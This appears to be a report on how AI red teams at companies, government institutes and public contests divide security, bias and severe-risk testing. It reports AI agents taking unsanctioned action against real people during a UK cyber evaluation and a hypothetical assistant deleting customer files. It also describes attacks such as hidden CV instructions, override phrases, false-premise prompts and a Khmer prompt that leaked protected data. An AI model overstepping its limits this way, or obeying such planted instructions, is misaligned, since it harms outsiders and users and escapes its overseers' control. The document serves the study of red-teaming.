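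Through EXTRA, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of outside specialists who can join red-teaming operations directly. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't owe Microsoft any particular results.

The recipients come from different traditions. One is the Sociotechnical Safety Lab, which Emily Tseng leads in a department of human-centred design at the University of Washington (Pistorius, 2026: *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). Another is a group at New York University that studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). Each received $25,000. If all 18 recipients received the same amount, Microsoft gave $450,000 in total, and no single gift would pay a full-time researcher for a year.

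Microsoft presented EXTRA mainly as a security project. It announced the programme on the same day as several cybersecurity products, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports. The announcement's two examples of funded research, attacks on AI systems and AI that helps defenders, both concern cybersecurity. Yet Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists the alliance among the partnerships that support its responsible-AI work. The programme may serve both purposes, or Microsoft may have emphasised in each document what its readers care about.

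The gifts can't show what the red team itself looks for, because Microsoft doesn't direct the laboratories' research. The network of specialists will be better evidence once Microsoft reports what they tested and which findings led to repairs. If the specialists are mostly people who know particular attacks, the team will have extended its security work to more countries. If they also include people who know how a chatbot's advice sounds to a grieving user in Tamil, or how employers in another country read a gap on a CV, they may notice harms that the present form tends to miss.

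The announcement also adds "alignment failures" to the red team's concerns, meaning cases in which an AI system pursues something its makers or users didn't want. For example, an assistant might delete a customer's files because that is the quickest way to finish a task. In the 2025 threat model an Actor is a person, so the tester would have to enter the customer as the Actor, even though the customer made an ordinary request, and put the assistant's behaviour under Weakness. The team handled the distressed user the same way, and in both cases the model describes the person harmed as the attacker.

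## How do other companies and government institutes divide the work?

Google separates the two kinds of work that Microsoft combined. Its AI Red Team is on the company's security side and works alongside an older team that attacks Google's ordinary computer systems. Other groups test for harmful content. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes the AI Red Team's mission as understanding how attackers of AI think, including foreign states, criminals, politically motivated hackers and malicious employees.

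The team starts every exercise with one of these attackers, decides what the attacker wants and can do, and then works out the steps. The team includes both people who know traditional security and people who know AI. If an attack on an AI system has to start inside Google's network, the older team may break in first and give the AI specialists the access they need.

Fabian and Rosenblatt name six kinds of attack: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), adversarial examples, data poisoning and exfiltration (theft of data or of the model itself). Fabian and Crisp used the same six categories in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role* (2023). The team says it keeps refining the list, but the category names are the same more than two and a half years later. A hidden line in a CV would count as a prompt attack, but the nine-point shortlisting gap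 doesn't fit any of the six categories.

Google's team has relaxed reproducibility, one of the usual standards for a security finding, though. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that attacking AI is closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to the reproducible exploits of traditional cybersecurity, because AI systems behave probabilistically. The technology itself may therefore lead a security team to think in rates and probabilities, even without responsible-AI colleagues to persuade it.

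The rules of engagement limit tests to systems that Google's parent company owns and manages, and forbid the use of real customer data. Testers create synthetic accounts and attack those. Using synthetic accounts hardly weakens a security test, because an invented account is about as good a target as a real one, but a fairness test depends much more on whether the invented applicants resemble real ones.

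The Trust and Safety team does what Fabian and Rosenblatt call "content abuse red teaming", and the AI Red Team draws on its insights. Another group, BRAIDS, which Google Research described in November 2023, builds tools for finding ethical and safety risks in generative AI. Its definition of adversarial testing covers inputs that are "malicious or inadvertently harmful", so it includes inputs from benign users.

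The two sides also report their results differently. The AI Red Team writes "attack narratives", accounts of how an attack unfolded, and compares its activity log with what the defenders noticed. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, describes a final report with safety rates, charts and examples of failures. It also warns that raters with different backgrounds or beliefs may label the same output differently. Each side has therefore kept its own profession's standard of proof. Separate teams don't have to settle which standard is right, but they may never learn much from each other. Fabian and Rosenblatt give no example of a content finding that changed a security exercise.

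### A shared framework at NVIDIA

NVIDIA describes its AI red team as a mix of data scientists and offensive security professionals who attack systems to improve them. The team works under information security and looks for three kinds of risk. Technical risk means that someone or something compromises a system through a flaw. Compliance risk means that the company breaks a rule and may be fined. Reputational risk means that a model's behaviour reflects badly on the company, and NVIDIA includes "broad societal impact" in this category. Under this scheme, a hiring model's unfair treatment of an applicant matters mainly because it might embarrass the company or lead to a fine.

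NVIDIA includes bias in its list of tests. Testers first gather information about the system, then look for ordinary software flaws and for weaknesses particular to AI models. The last part, "harm and abuse", covers models that are biased "intentionally or unintentionally" and models that don't suit the setting in which people use them. NVIDIA admits that such scenarios are unfamiliar to many security practitioners and says it includes them partly to make technical teams consider them.

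NVIDIA suggests that responsible-AI teams can handle this part, but it prefers to have all the skills on "the same or adjacent teams" because people learn from each other. Security testers have become co-authors of academic papers, and data scientists have received credit for CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. This is a good example of Galison's trading zone, because each group gains something that the other group's profession values. But NVIDIA mentions no comparable reward for finding that a model is biased.

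One of the seven practice scenarios in NVIDIA's framework shows how responsible-AI concerns can be overlooked. In it, a model performs worse than it should in certain regions, and teams discuss whether a technical vulnerability caused the problem, whether it affects the development process and who is responsible for the model. A responsible-AI practitioner would also want to know who lives in those regions and how the errors harm them.

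The team's later publications are closer to its security roots. Four posts from September and October 2025, listed on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page, cover attacks on coding tools, practical security advice, stages of an attack and the proper use of CVEs. According to the title of the last one, CVEs belong in "Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models". If the industry follows that advice, a tester who finds a biased model can't get a CVE for it. Blog posts are an incomplete record of a team's work, however, and security findings may be easier to publish.

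### Outside experts at OpenAI and specialists at Anthropic

OpenAI relies heavily on people from outside the company, as it did when more than 50 experts tested GPT-4. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI works with selected red-teamers who look for vulnerabilities in its products. The British and American government institutes have also studied ChatGPT's abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and later tested OpenAI's agents.

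According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's red-teaming lead in 2024 was Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher who had previously worked at Facebook studying the effects of social media on elections. That background is closer to responsible AI than to security, yet the institutes' tests of OpenAI's products concern national security. This example involves only one person, but it suggests that a leader's profession is an unreliable guide to a programme's priorities.

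A company that relies on outside experts can change what it looks for by inviting different people. To find the shortlisting gap, OpenAI might have to invite an employment lawyer or someone who studies hiring, but it would invite one only if it already suspected a problem in shortlisting.

Anthropic has changed its approach more visibly. In 2022 it paid several hundred crowdworkers to make a model behave badly. It now has a Frontier Red Team that concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This work required different staff, because crowdworkers can recognise an insult but few could judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. Specialists can judge that, but they may be no better than anyone else at noticing when a model writes condescendingly about mothers.

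### A third tradition: severe risks

Chemists, biologists and other specialists in severe risks now influence what many red teams look for. These risks include biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The specialists have adopted the security field's focus on adversaries, but they also look for harm that involves no breach. For example, a chatbot could teach a beginner to make a nerve agent by correctly answering a question, without anyone breaking into the system or stealing data. The victims may be people who have never used the chatbot.

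| | Security | Responsible AI | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical actor | Intruder or cheat | Often an ordinary user | Malicious user, or the AI system itself |
| Example | Hidden line in a CV changes the ranking | Assistant shortlists one group less often | Model helps a beginner make a poison |
| Usual victim | The organisation | A person or group that the system treats unfairly | Possibly thousands of strangers |
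| Usual evidence | An attack that works | A comparison between groups | A comparison of what people can do with and without the model |

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and strategic deception by AI systems, but not bias. The laboratory analyses each risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the "enabling capability". A security engineer would recognise the first two but would expect the third to be a weakness. Developers can usually repair a weakness without making the product worse, but removing a capability, such as the ability to explain chemistry, would take away one of the reasons people use the model.

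Severe-risk testers often try to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do. Imagine that 100 beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with a chatbot, and 100 similar people attempt it with only a search engine. If 12 succeed with the chatbot and 7 without it, the uplift is 5 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 100) ≈ 0.041,

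or about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points and the uplift would be clear.

A responsible-AI practitioner uses the same kind of calculation for the shortlisting gap, although this one concerns an adversary. The two professions may still react differently to the small trial. Someone who worries about mass poisoning has good reason to act on a 5-point estimate before a trial with 2,000 volunteers has confirmed it, because waiting could be disastrous. But acting too early would deny chemists and students useful help because of a danger that may not exist.

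The US standards agency, NIST, is still working out how to run such tests. In November 2026 it requested comments on a draft guide, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now uses for AI.

A cheaper method is to test the model with a set of questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

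Scale also examined whether models recognised the danger. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dual-use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This finding is useful for assessing safeguards. The accuracy scores are less informative about uplift, because the test doesn't measure whether a beginner could understand the answers and use them in a laboratory.

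According to Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry as the subject. The chemists who wrote and reviewed the questions could decide what made a good question, but not which subject the questions covered.

Loss of control is the risk that departs most from the usual idea of an adversary. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a routine cyber evaluation. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI changed its testing procedures and concluded that harm can arise even when nobody deliberately misuses a model. Responsible-AI practitioners had long made the same point about harm to applicants and chatbot users. But AISI reached that conclusion after agents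 attacked outsiders, and a tester looking for similar attacks has no particular reason to compare shortlisting rates between groups of applicants.

### Is bias still on the list?

Bias still appears on public lists of AI risks. The testing company Gray Swan includes it among the nine risk areas in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports safety results for 78 models. Four of these areas are "catastrophic" risks: chemical risks, biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five are "general" risks: bias, security, data protection, harmful content and human–AI interaction.

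This grouping ranks ordinary security equal to bias and puts the severe-risk specialists' subjects above both. Security and responsible-AI staff may therefore no longer be the only professions competing for testers' time. A company that moves money from bias testing to biological risks may also take some from its security engineers.

Gray Swan gives bias less prominence than several other subjects. The five benchmarks it features on the tracker's front page measure safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, cheating by agents, hidden instructions and flattery. In early December 2026, the headline figures for the four newest models covered chemical and biological misuse, cheating, flattery and manipulative design. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, for example, was a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would break its safeguards. Someone choosing a model for a hiring tool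 would have to look further for information on discrimination.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Governments have made similar choices, and Britain has been the most explicit. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the institute would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

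Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and the public expected an organisation like the institute to deal with them. Other parts of Kyle's department would handle bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination. This division is reasonable in principle, but the letter doesn't make anyone responsible for examining the latest models for discrimination, which is a different task from paying people to develop remedies.

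The new boundary leaves some responsible-AI work within the institute's scope. Trust and safety teams have handled images of child sexual abuse as a content problem for years, and these images stayed in scope because making them is a crime. The government also set up a new team for criminal misuse. Unfair treatment of job applicants is against the law in Britain too, but it is generally a matter for employment tribunals, not the police.

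Officials insisted that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. A ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the new name reflects the priorities the team had "always focussed on". UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests since November 2023 as covering national security and public safety, though the institute wrote this after the change. Sunak's words show that the original mission included bias, but not that anyone at the institute spent much time testing for it.

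Critics think the stated mission matters anyway. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, points to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. He warns that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact calls the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

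Kyle and Birtwistle both cited the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle cited its warning that AI models themselves might become a danger. Birtwistle, in a statement that appears at greater length in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, cited its conclusion that AI can amplify bias and cause discrimination. The review supports both claims, so it doesn't establish which risk deserves the institute's limited staff. Each also said that the public supported their position.

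Khlaaf (2025), a specialist in safety-critical systems, raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She welcomed closer attention to security but feared that the institute would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approve military uses of AI too early. On this view, an institute could stop studying bias entirely and still do its security work badly. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry. The press release announcing the institute's transition had also announced a government agreement with Anthropic.

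### The American institute changes its name twice

On 3 June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered unnecessary.

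Unlike the British announcement, this one doesn't exclude bias by name. A nine-point shortlisting gap is demonstrable by anyone with 1,000 applications. But the centre evaluates risks to national security, and an unfair hiring tool would be hard to describe as one.

Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a move away from long-term risks and public accountability, and towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, is more reassuring and says the institute's "core mission" would continue. Both views could be right if the staff kept running much the same tests while the government changed its reasons for wanting them.

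The second change came after President Trump announced in September 2026 that the United States would call AI "super intelligence", as CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This time the official remit barely changed. The list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the list from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

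### What the institutes test now

Cybersecurity dominates the recent published assessments of both CAISI and UK AISI. CAISI (2026) examined GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. It also judged the model's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same conclusion using its own narrow cyber tasks, so the result probably doesn't depend much on one team's habits. The two institutes tested another Chinese model together in July 2026, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities.

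The British institute's research is broader than these tests. In a review of its year, UK AISI says its partnership with Google DeepMind includes work on AI's effects on the economy and on "socio-affective alignment", which concerns people's social and emotional relationships with AI. Both subjects would be familiar to a responsible-AI practitioner. The institute is evidently still somewhat interested in how AI affects ordinary people, even though bias is no longer a focus.

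Work with the institutes may also influence whom companies hire. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with both institutes that cover national security and public safety. A company that expects government experts to examine its model for cyber and chemical risks has a strong reason to employ people who can look for those risks first. That reason doesn't apply to fairness testers if the government experts aren't interested in fairness, though laws against discrimination may provide another reason to employ them.

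The American centre is much smaller than the British institute, and outsiders can now see less of its work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre had no permanent leader, and former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties might bring the centre more money and influence.

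CAISI still publishes guidance, such as its draft on uplift, and NIST lists new advice from the centre on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. But by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular models. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that month but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the reports and the framework, outsiders can read the centre's official duties but can't check which risks its testers look for.

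## What happens when bug bounties and hacking contests are used to find bias?

Public contests are easier to examine than the work of companies and government institutes, because the organisers have to tell entrants what counts as success and how many points it earns. Several organisers have used security formats, such as the bug bounty or the capture-the-flag contest, to look for unfairness. Twitter was the first, after a complaint about cropped photographs.

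### Twitter's bias bounty

In September 2020 a white PhD student, Colin Madland, pointed out that Twitter's image previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, and Twitter's machine-learning ethics team spent four months investigating. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), the team found that the cropping software tended to favour white people over Black people and women over men.

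The software predicted which point in a picture would most attract a viewer's eye, then centred the crop there. Twitter's analysis, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), explains that choosing a single point can magnify small disparities. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.50, the first gets the whole preview. The researchers also thought that fairness metrics would miss some harms. A crop centred on a woman's body can be degrading because of the long history of objectifying women, even if the software doesn't systematically prefer such crops.

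Twitter began to phase out the software in May 2021. From 30 July to 6 August, it invited outsiders to look for further harms and called the contest the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, could examine the model and its code and compete for $7,000 in prizes.

The ethics team borrowed a good deal from security. It announced the winners at DEF CON, and the four judges included Twitter's head of security, a co-founder of the conference's AI Village and the founder of a cryptography non-profit. But Twitter's Information Security organisation didn't run the contest, and Twitter warned that it would close any bias report sent to its ordinary security bounty as "Not Applicable". The security bounty continued after the week-long contest ended, and it still didn't cover bias.

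### Points for harm

Kyra Yee, an engineer on the ethics team, told Tech Brew that judging a security bounty is "pretty black-and-white" because either you can hack into something or you can't. People disagree much more about what is harmful. The team still had to rank the entries, so it wrote a scoring rubric, which *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes in detail.

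The rubric separated unintentional harms, which an ordinary picture could cause, from intentional ones, which required a doctored picture. Unintentional harms earned more points. In both groups, denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than reputational, psychological or economic harm. The judges then rated each entry on criteria such as severity, the number of people affected and the clarity of the evidence. They also considered how likely an unintentional harm was to happen, and how little skill an attacker would need to cause an intentional one. The rubric therefore had separate scoring for harms that arise with benign users, which CVSS lacks.

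One entrant, mattjdavis, in *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, published a self-assessment that shows how the points worked. The entry paired words in 12 languages and recorded which word the software preferred. It strongly preferred Latin script, but the words differed in length, so mattjdavis made up nonsense words of equal width and tried again. The preference remained, although Tamil also did well. If the harm was "erasure" of a culture, the score was

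15 × (1.2 + 1.2 + 1.3 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 93,

where 15 is the base score for the type of harm and the other numbers are the ratings. If the harm was "ex-nomination", which here means treating Latin script as the human norm, the score was 124. (The entry still shows a base of 15 for this, but the total requires 20.) The same evidence was thus worth a third more under another name.

Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. Small groups sometimes suffer the worst harms, and Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said the rule would discourage researchers from studying problems that affect trans people. In the language entry, lowering the rating for number of people affected from 1.2 to 1.0 would reduce the score only from 93 to 90. But someone with a week to choose a topic might still choose one that affects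 a larger group, and a few points could decide a close contest.

The judges and the ethics team ran into the rubric's limits. Some team members cared strongly about entries that weren't going to win, so they hastily added "honorable mentions" for important findings with low scores. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't check how the judges applied the criteria.

### What the winners found

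Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student in security and privacy, won first prize. Kulynych generated realistic faces, changed their features and recorded which changes made the software rate a face as more interesting. ZDNet reports that the rating rose in 37% of cases when skin colour was changed, in about 25% when features were made more stereotypically feminine, and in 18% each when faces were made younger or slimmer. The 37% includes warmer and more saturated skin as well as lighter skin, so it doesn't measure the effect of lighter skin alone.

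The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that other winners found the software sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic and lighter-skinned emoji over darker ones. Twitter's own study had concentrated on race and gender, so the outsiders widened the search.

These findings rest on comparisons, as a responsible-AI practitioner would expect. A single bad crop would have made a weak entry, because Twitter had asked for quantitative and qualitative methods and for code the judges could use to repeat the test.

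The deadline moved the standard of proof partway towards the one used in security. Kulynych admitted that a week left too little time for rigour and that some entries might be false alarms, but considered these drawbacks worth accepting. If companies hear about a possible harm early, the software doesn't stay in use for years while academics collect proof. This approach is reasonable if someone checks the reports afterwards. Otherwise, the company may end up with a list of suspicions that it can easily ignore.

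### What carries over from a bug bounty

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League published a study of whether bug bounties could work for harms caused by algorithms. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) reports that Josh Kenway and four colleagues interviewed people who run bounties, reviewed the literature and examined Twitter's contest. They found a few companies already using bounties for problems other than security, but no established best practice. Rockstar Games, for instance, paid for reports of systematic errors in software that flags cheating players.

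Open access is one part of the format that is also useful for finding bias. Academics who audit a company's software from outside can spend months or years on it, partly because they can't see the code, while entrants in Twitter's contest got the model immediately. However, companies are likely to give the most access to the software that matters least. Kucenko and colleagues quote Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, who called the cropping tool "relatively unimportant" and noted that the algorithms behind Twitter's timeline and advertising stayed closed.

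Bias contests also pay for findings, but less than security bounties do. The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases* compares the prizes with Twitter's security bounty, which paid $7,700 for a flaw that let someone take over an account, more than the five bias prizes combined. About 25 entrants received nothing, and neither did the users who had first exposed the problem. Kayser-Bril attributes this to the fact that the people whom bias harms aren't paying customers, and regulators seldom force companies to act.

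Twitter let entrants publish their findings after a set period without its approval, so the security practice of public disclosure also carried over in this case. Disclosure is less assured elsewhere. Bounty platforms are paid by the companies whose products they test, and the League found that this tends to make them favour those companies in decisions about publication. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc, without a structured process like that of software security.

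It is harder to tell who should fix a bias than who should fix a security flaw. When Microsoft's testers found an outdated FFmpeg, its developers knew which component to replace. Twitter's cropping model had learned from records of where people looked, and the people in such studies are often college students. Jutta Williams, a product lead on the ethics team, said that everyone then reuses these models in other products. Whoever collected the data, trained the model or decided to crop photos automatically might be responsible. Twitter's remedy was to change the design so that most photos appeared whole.

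The League argues that companies need "digestive systems" for reports of harm, meaning people and procedures to assess the reports and act on them. Security departments built theirs over many years, and a bounty is only one part of such a system. Kulynych made the deeper objection that a hunt for bias "pre-supposes that the system should exist". A feed that spreads clickbait to keep people scrolling has no bug to fix, because it is working as its makers intended.

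Under a scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues, which Kucenko and colleagues summarise, a bias hunter submits a group for which a model performs badly and a better model for that group. If the improvement holds up on data the hunter hasn't seen, an algorithm merges it into the original model without making other groups worse off. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated methods did best. The scheme gives the hiring assistant's owner an improved model to install, but it can't help if the employer's files contain hardly anyone from the group concerned. It also pays more for larger improvements and larger groups, and Costanza-Chock objected to Twitter's rubric because it favoured large groups.

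### Why bias bounties stayed rare

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter, now X, never held another. The market research firm Forrester had predicted that many large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022, but Kucenko and colleagues found only five programmes, all American, when they searched in November 2024. Twitter was still the only company that had run one on its own AI tool.

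After Twitter opened its model, an NBC News headline called it a "racist algorithm" that was "also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic". Such publicity is unlikely to have encouraged other companies to open theirs. A company that keeps its model closed avoids these headlines, and readers may never learn that its model has the same problem.

The format survived mainly outside the companies that make AI. Chowdhury's non-profit, Humane Intelligence, has run a series of bias bounties, including one on accessibility in late 2025. In 2024 the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in a language model and required no coding experience. The winner, a security professional named Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Security training evidently doesn't stop people from finding bias when they are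 asked to look for it.

Winners across the programmes came mainly from quantitative fields such as engineering and data science. This may only be because people in those fields are good at contests that involve building models. But if people who have experienced a harm have little chance of a prize because they can't code, the organisers lose one of the main benefits of opening the search to the public.

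### Twenty-one tasks at DEF CON

The largest of these contests took place at DEF CON in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models fail at 21 tasks. The organisers' data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, include 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The organisers' own figure is 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts.)

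The organisers linked each task to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They put 11 of the 21 tasks under "Algorithmic Discrimination", including false statements about political history, so the label covered much more than unfair treatment of a group. The table combines their counts with success rates from ITPro Today.

| Task: make the model... | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
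|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | Over 50% |
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call one group less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently ("overcorrection") | 191 | 40% |

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the 24% is the share of claimed successes that graders accepted. It depends on how strict the graders were as well as on how the models behaved. An attack success rate would need to include failed attempts in the denominator. These rates therefore don't show that the models were bad at arithmetic but fairly free of bias.

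The tasks also covered only some kinds of bias. The "less valuable" task required participants to make the model state the prejudice openly, but the hiring assistant could give one group lower scores in every pool of applicants without ever doing so. The stereotype task required a factual error, such as concluding that Elon Musk is Black because he comes from Africa. Subtler stereotypes, such as describing women as "supportive" in the assistant's summaries, would not have counted.

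Overcorrection was the task closest to a fairness test, since participants had to show how the model responded to both groups. It attracted the fewest conversations, about 1% of the total, compared with 13% for the credit card task. Perhaps hackers prefer trying to steal a secret, or perhaps comparing responses is tedious when time is short. But the second least popular task, false information about citizens' rights, needed no comparison, so the extra work of comparing can't be the whole explanation.

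The organisers' analysis, published in 2024, shows that people can still learn about benign users from a hacking contest. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the model described the country's large ore reserves. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the analysts' conclusion that "innocent actors" may accidentally steer a model this way just by mentioning their opinions. Chowdhury therefore thought companies should worry less about elaborate tricks.

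The analysts couldn't say much about particular products because the data didn't identify the companies, and some had supplied research models with little safety training while others had added extra layers of protection. According to CSET, the AI Village changed its aim for the 2024 contest and asked for major flaws in a model, not one-off jailbreaks.

### Choosing testers by their scores

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three more exercises that Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. They argue that companies' own red teams are often too uniform, and that members of the public can help cover more of the ways a system might cause harm.

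The first was an online pilot with NIST in September and October. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television. The aim was to produce as many bad outputs as possible.

The second took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, on 24–26 October. Four companies or other owners submitted office software that used generative AI. Two teams attacked it to test for six categories of risk, and assessed how useful NIST's list of risks was for this testing. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot.

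Skill at extracting spoilers probably carries over to other prompting tasks, so the choice makes sense if the aim is to find many failures quickly. The choice is more doubtful if the aim is to find many kinds of failure, because someone who discovers one trick and repeats it 40 times can outscore a person who notices a single problem that nobody else has seen.

Suppose that 20 of the 457 participants knew from experience how employers judge people who return to work after caring for a child. A random group of 30 participants would have about a one in four chance of including none of them. If they were only half as likely as others to reach the top 30, perhaps because they had less practice with chatbots, the chance that the top 30 included none of them would be about one in two. If their knowledge had no connection with their scores, choosing by score would not make it more likely that all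 20 were left out.

Kennedy and colleagues say the selection still produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. That is some evidence against the worry, though they had no randomly chosen team for comparison. The six categories also limited what any team would look for. An organiser could test the effect of selection by giving the same software to 15 top scorers and 15 people drawn at random, then counting the types of harm that only one group found.

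### Cultural bias in nine countries

For the third exercise, Singapore's digital development authority, IMDA, chose testers for their subject expertise. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries tested four models in November 2024. Before the contest, they worked out which stereotypes mattered most in each country. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. However, each country concentrated on only three concerns, and the results have no separate category for disability or sexual orientation.

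IMDA told the testers to write as benign users would. It also gave points for covering different kinds of bias and for varying the prompts, so repeating one trick was a poor strategy. Trained annotators used a written guide to borderline cases and accepted 1,335 of 2,209 submissions. Flattering questions worked particularly well. For example, asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people produced a stereotype more readily than asking which has the ugliest.

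IMDA found that 86.1% of the successes took only one prompt, and concluded that bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. The 86.1% figure is partly a result of the scoring, because IMDA deliberately rewarded single prompts, which are easier to turn into automated tests. The testers were also looking for bias, even when they wrote prompts as if they weren't. The exercise shows that ordinary-sounding questions can produce stereotypes in many languages, but it doesn't measure how often people would encounter them in everyday use.

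The next challenge, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), was about security. More than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps in a capture-the-flag contest. Nobody needed a guide to borderline cases because a captured flag proved that an attack had worked, and points depended on how often others solved the same task. The organisers were still interested in language. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data in English, but in Khmer the same app revealed it immediately when asked whether it knew any special words.

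### A security sequence for safety testing

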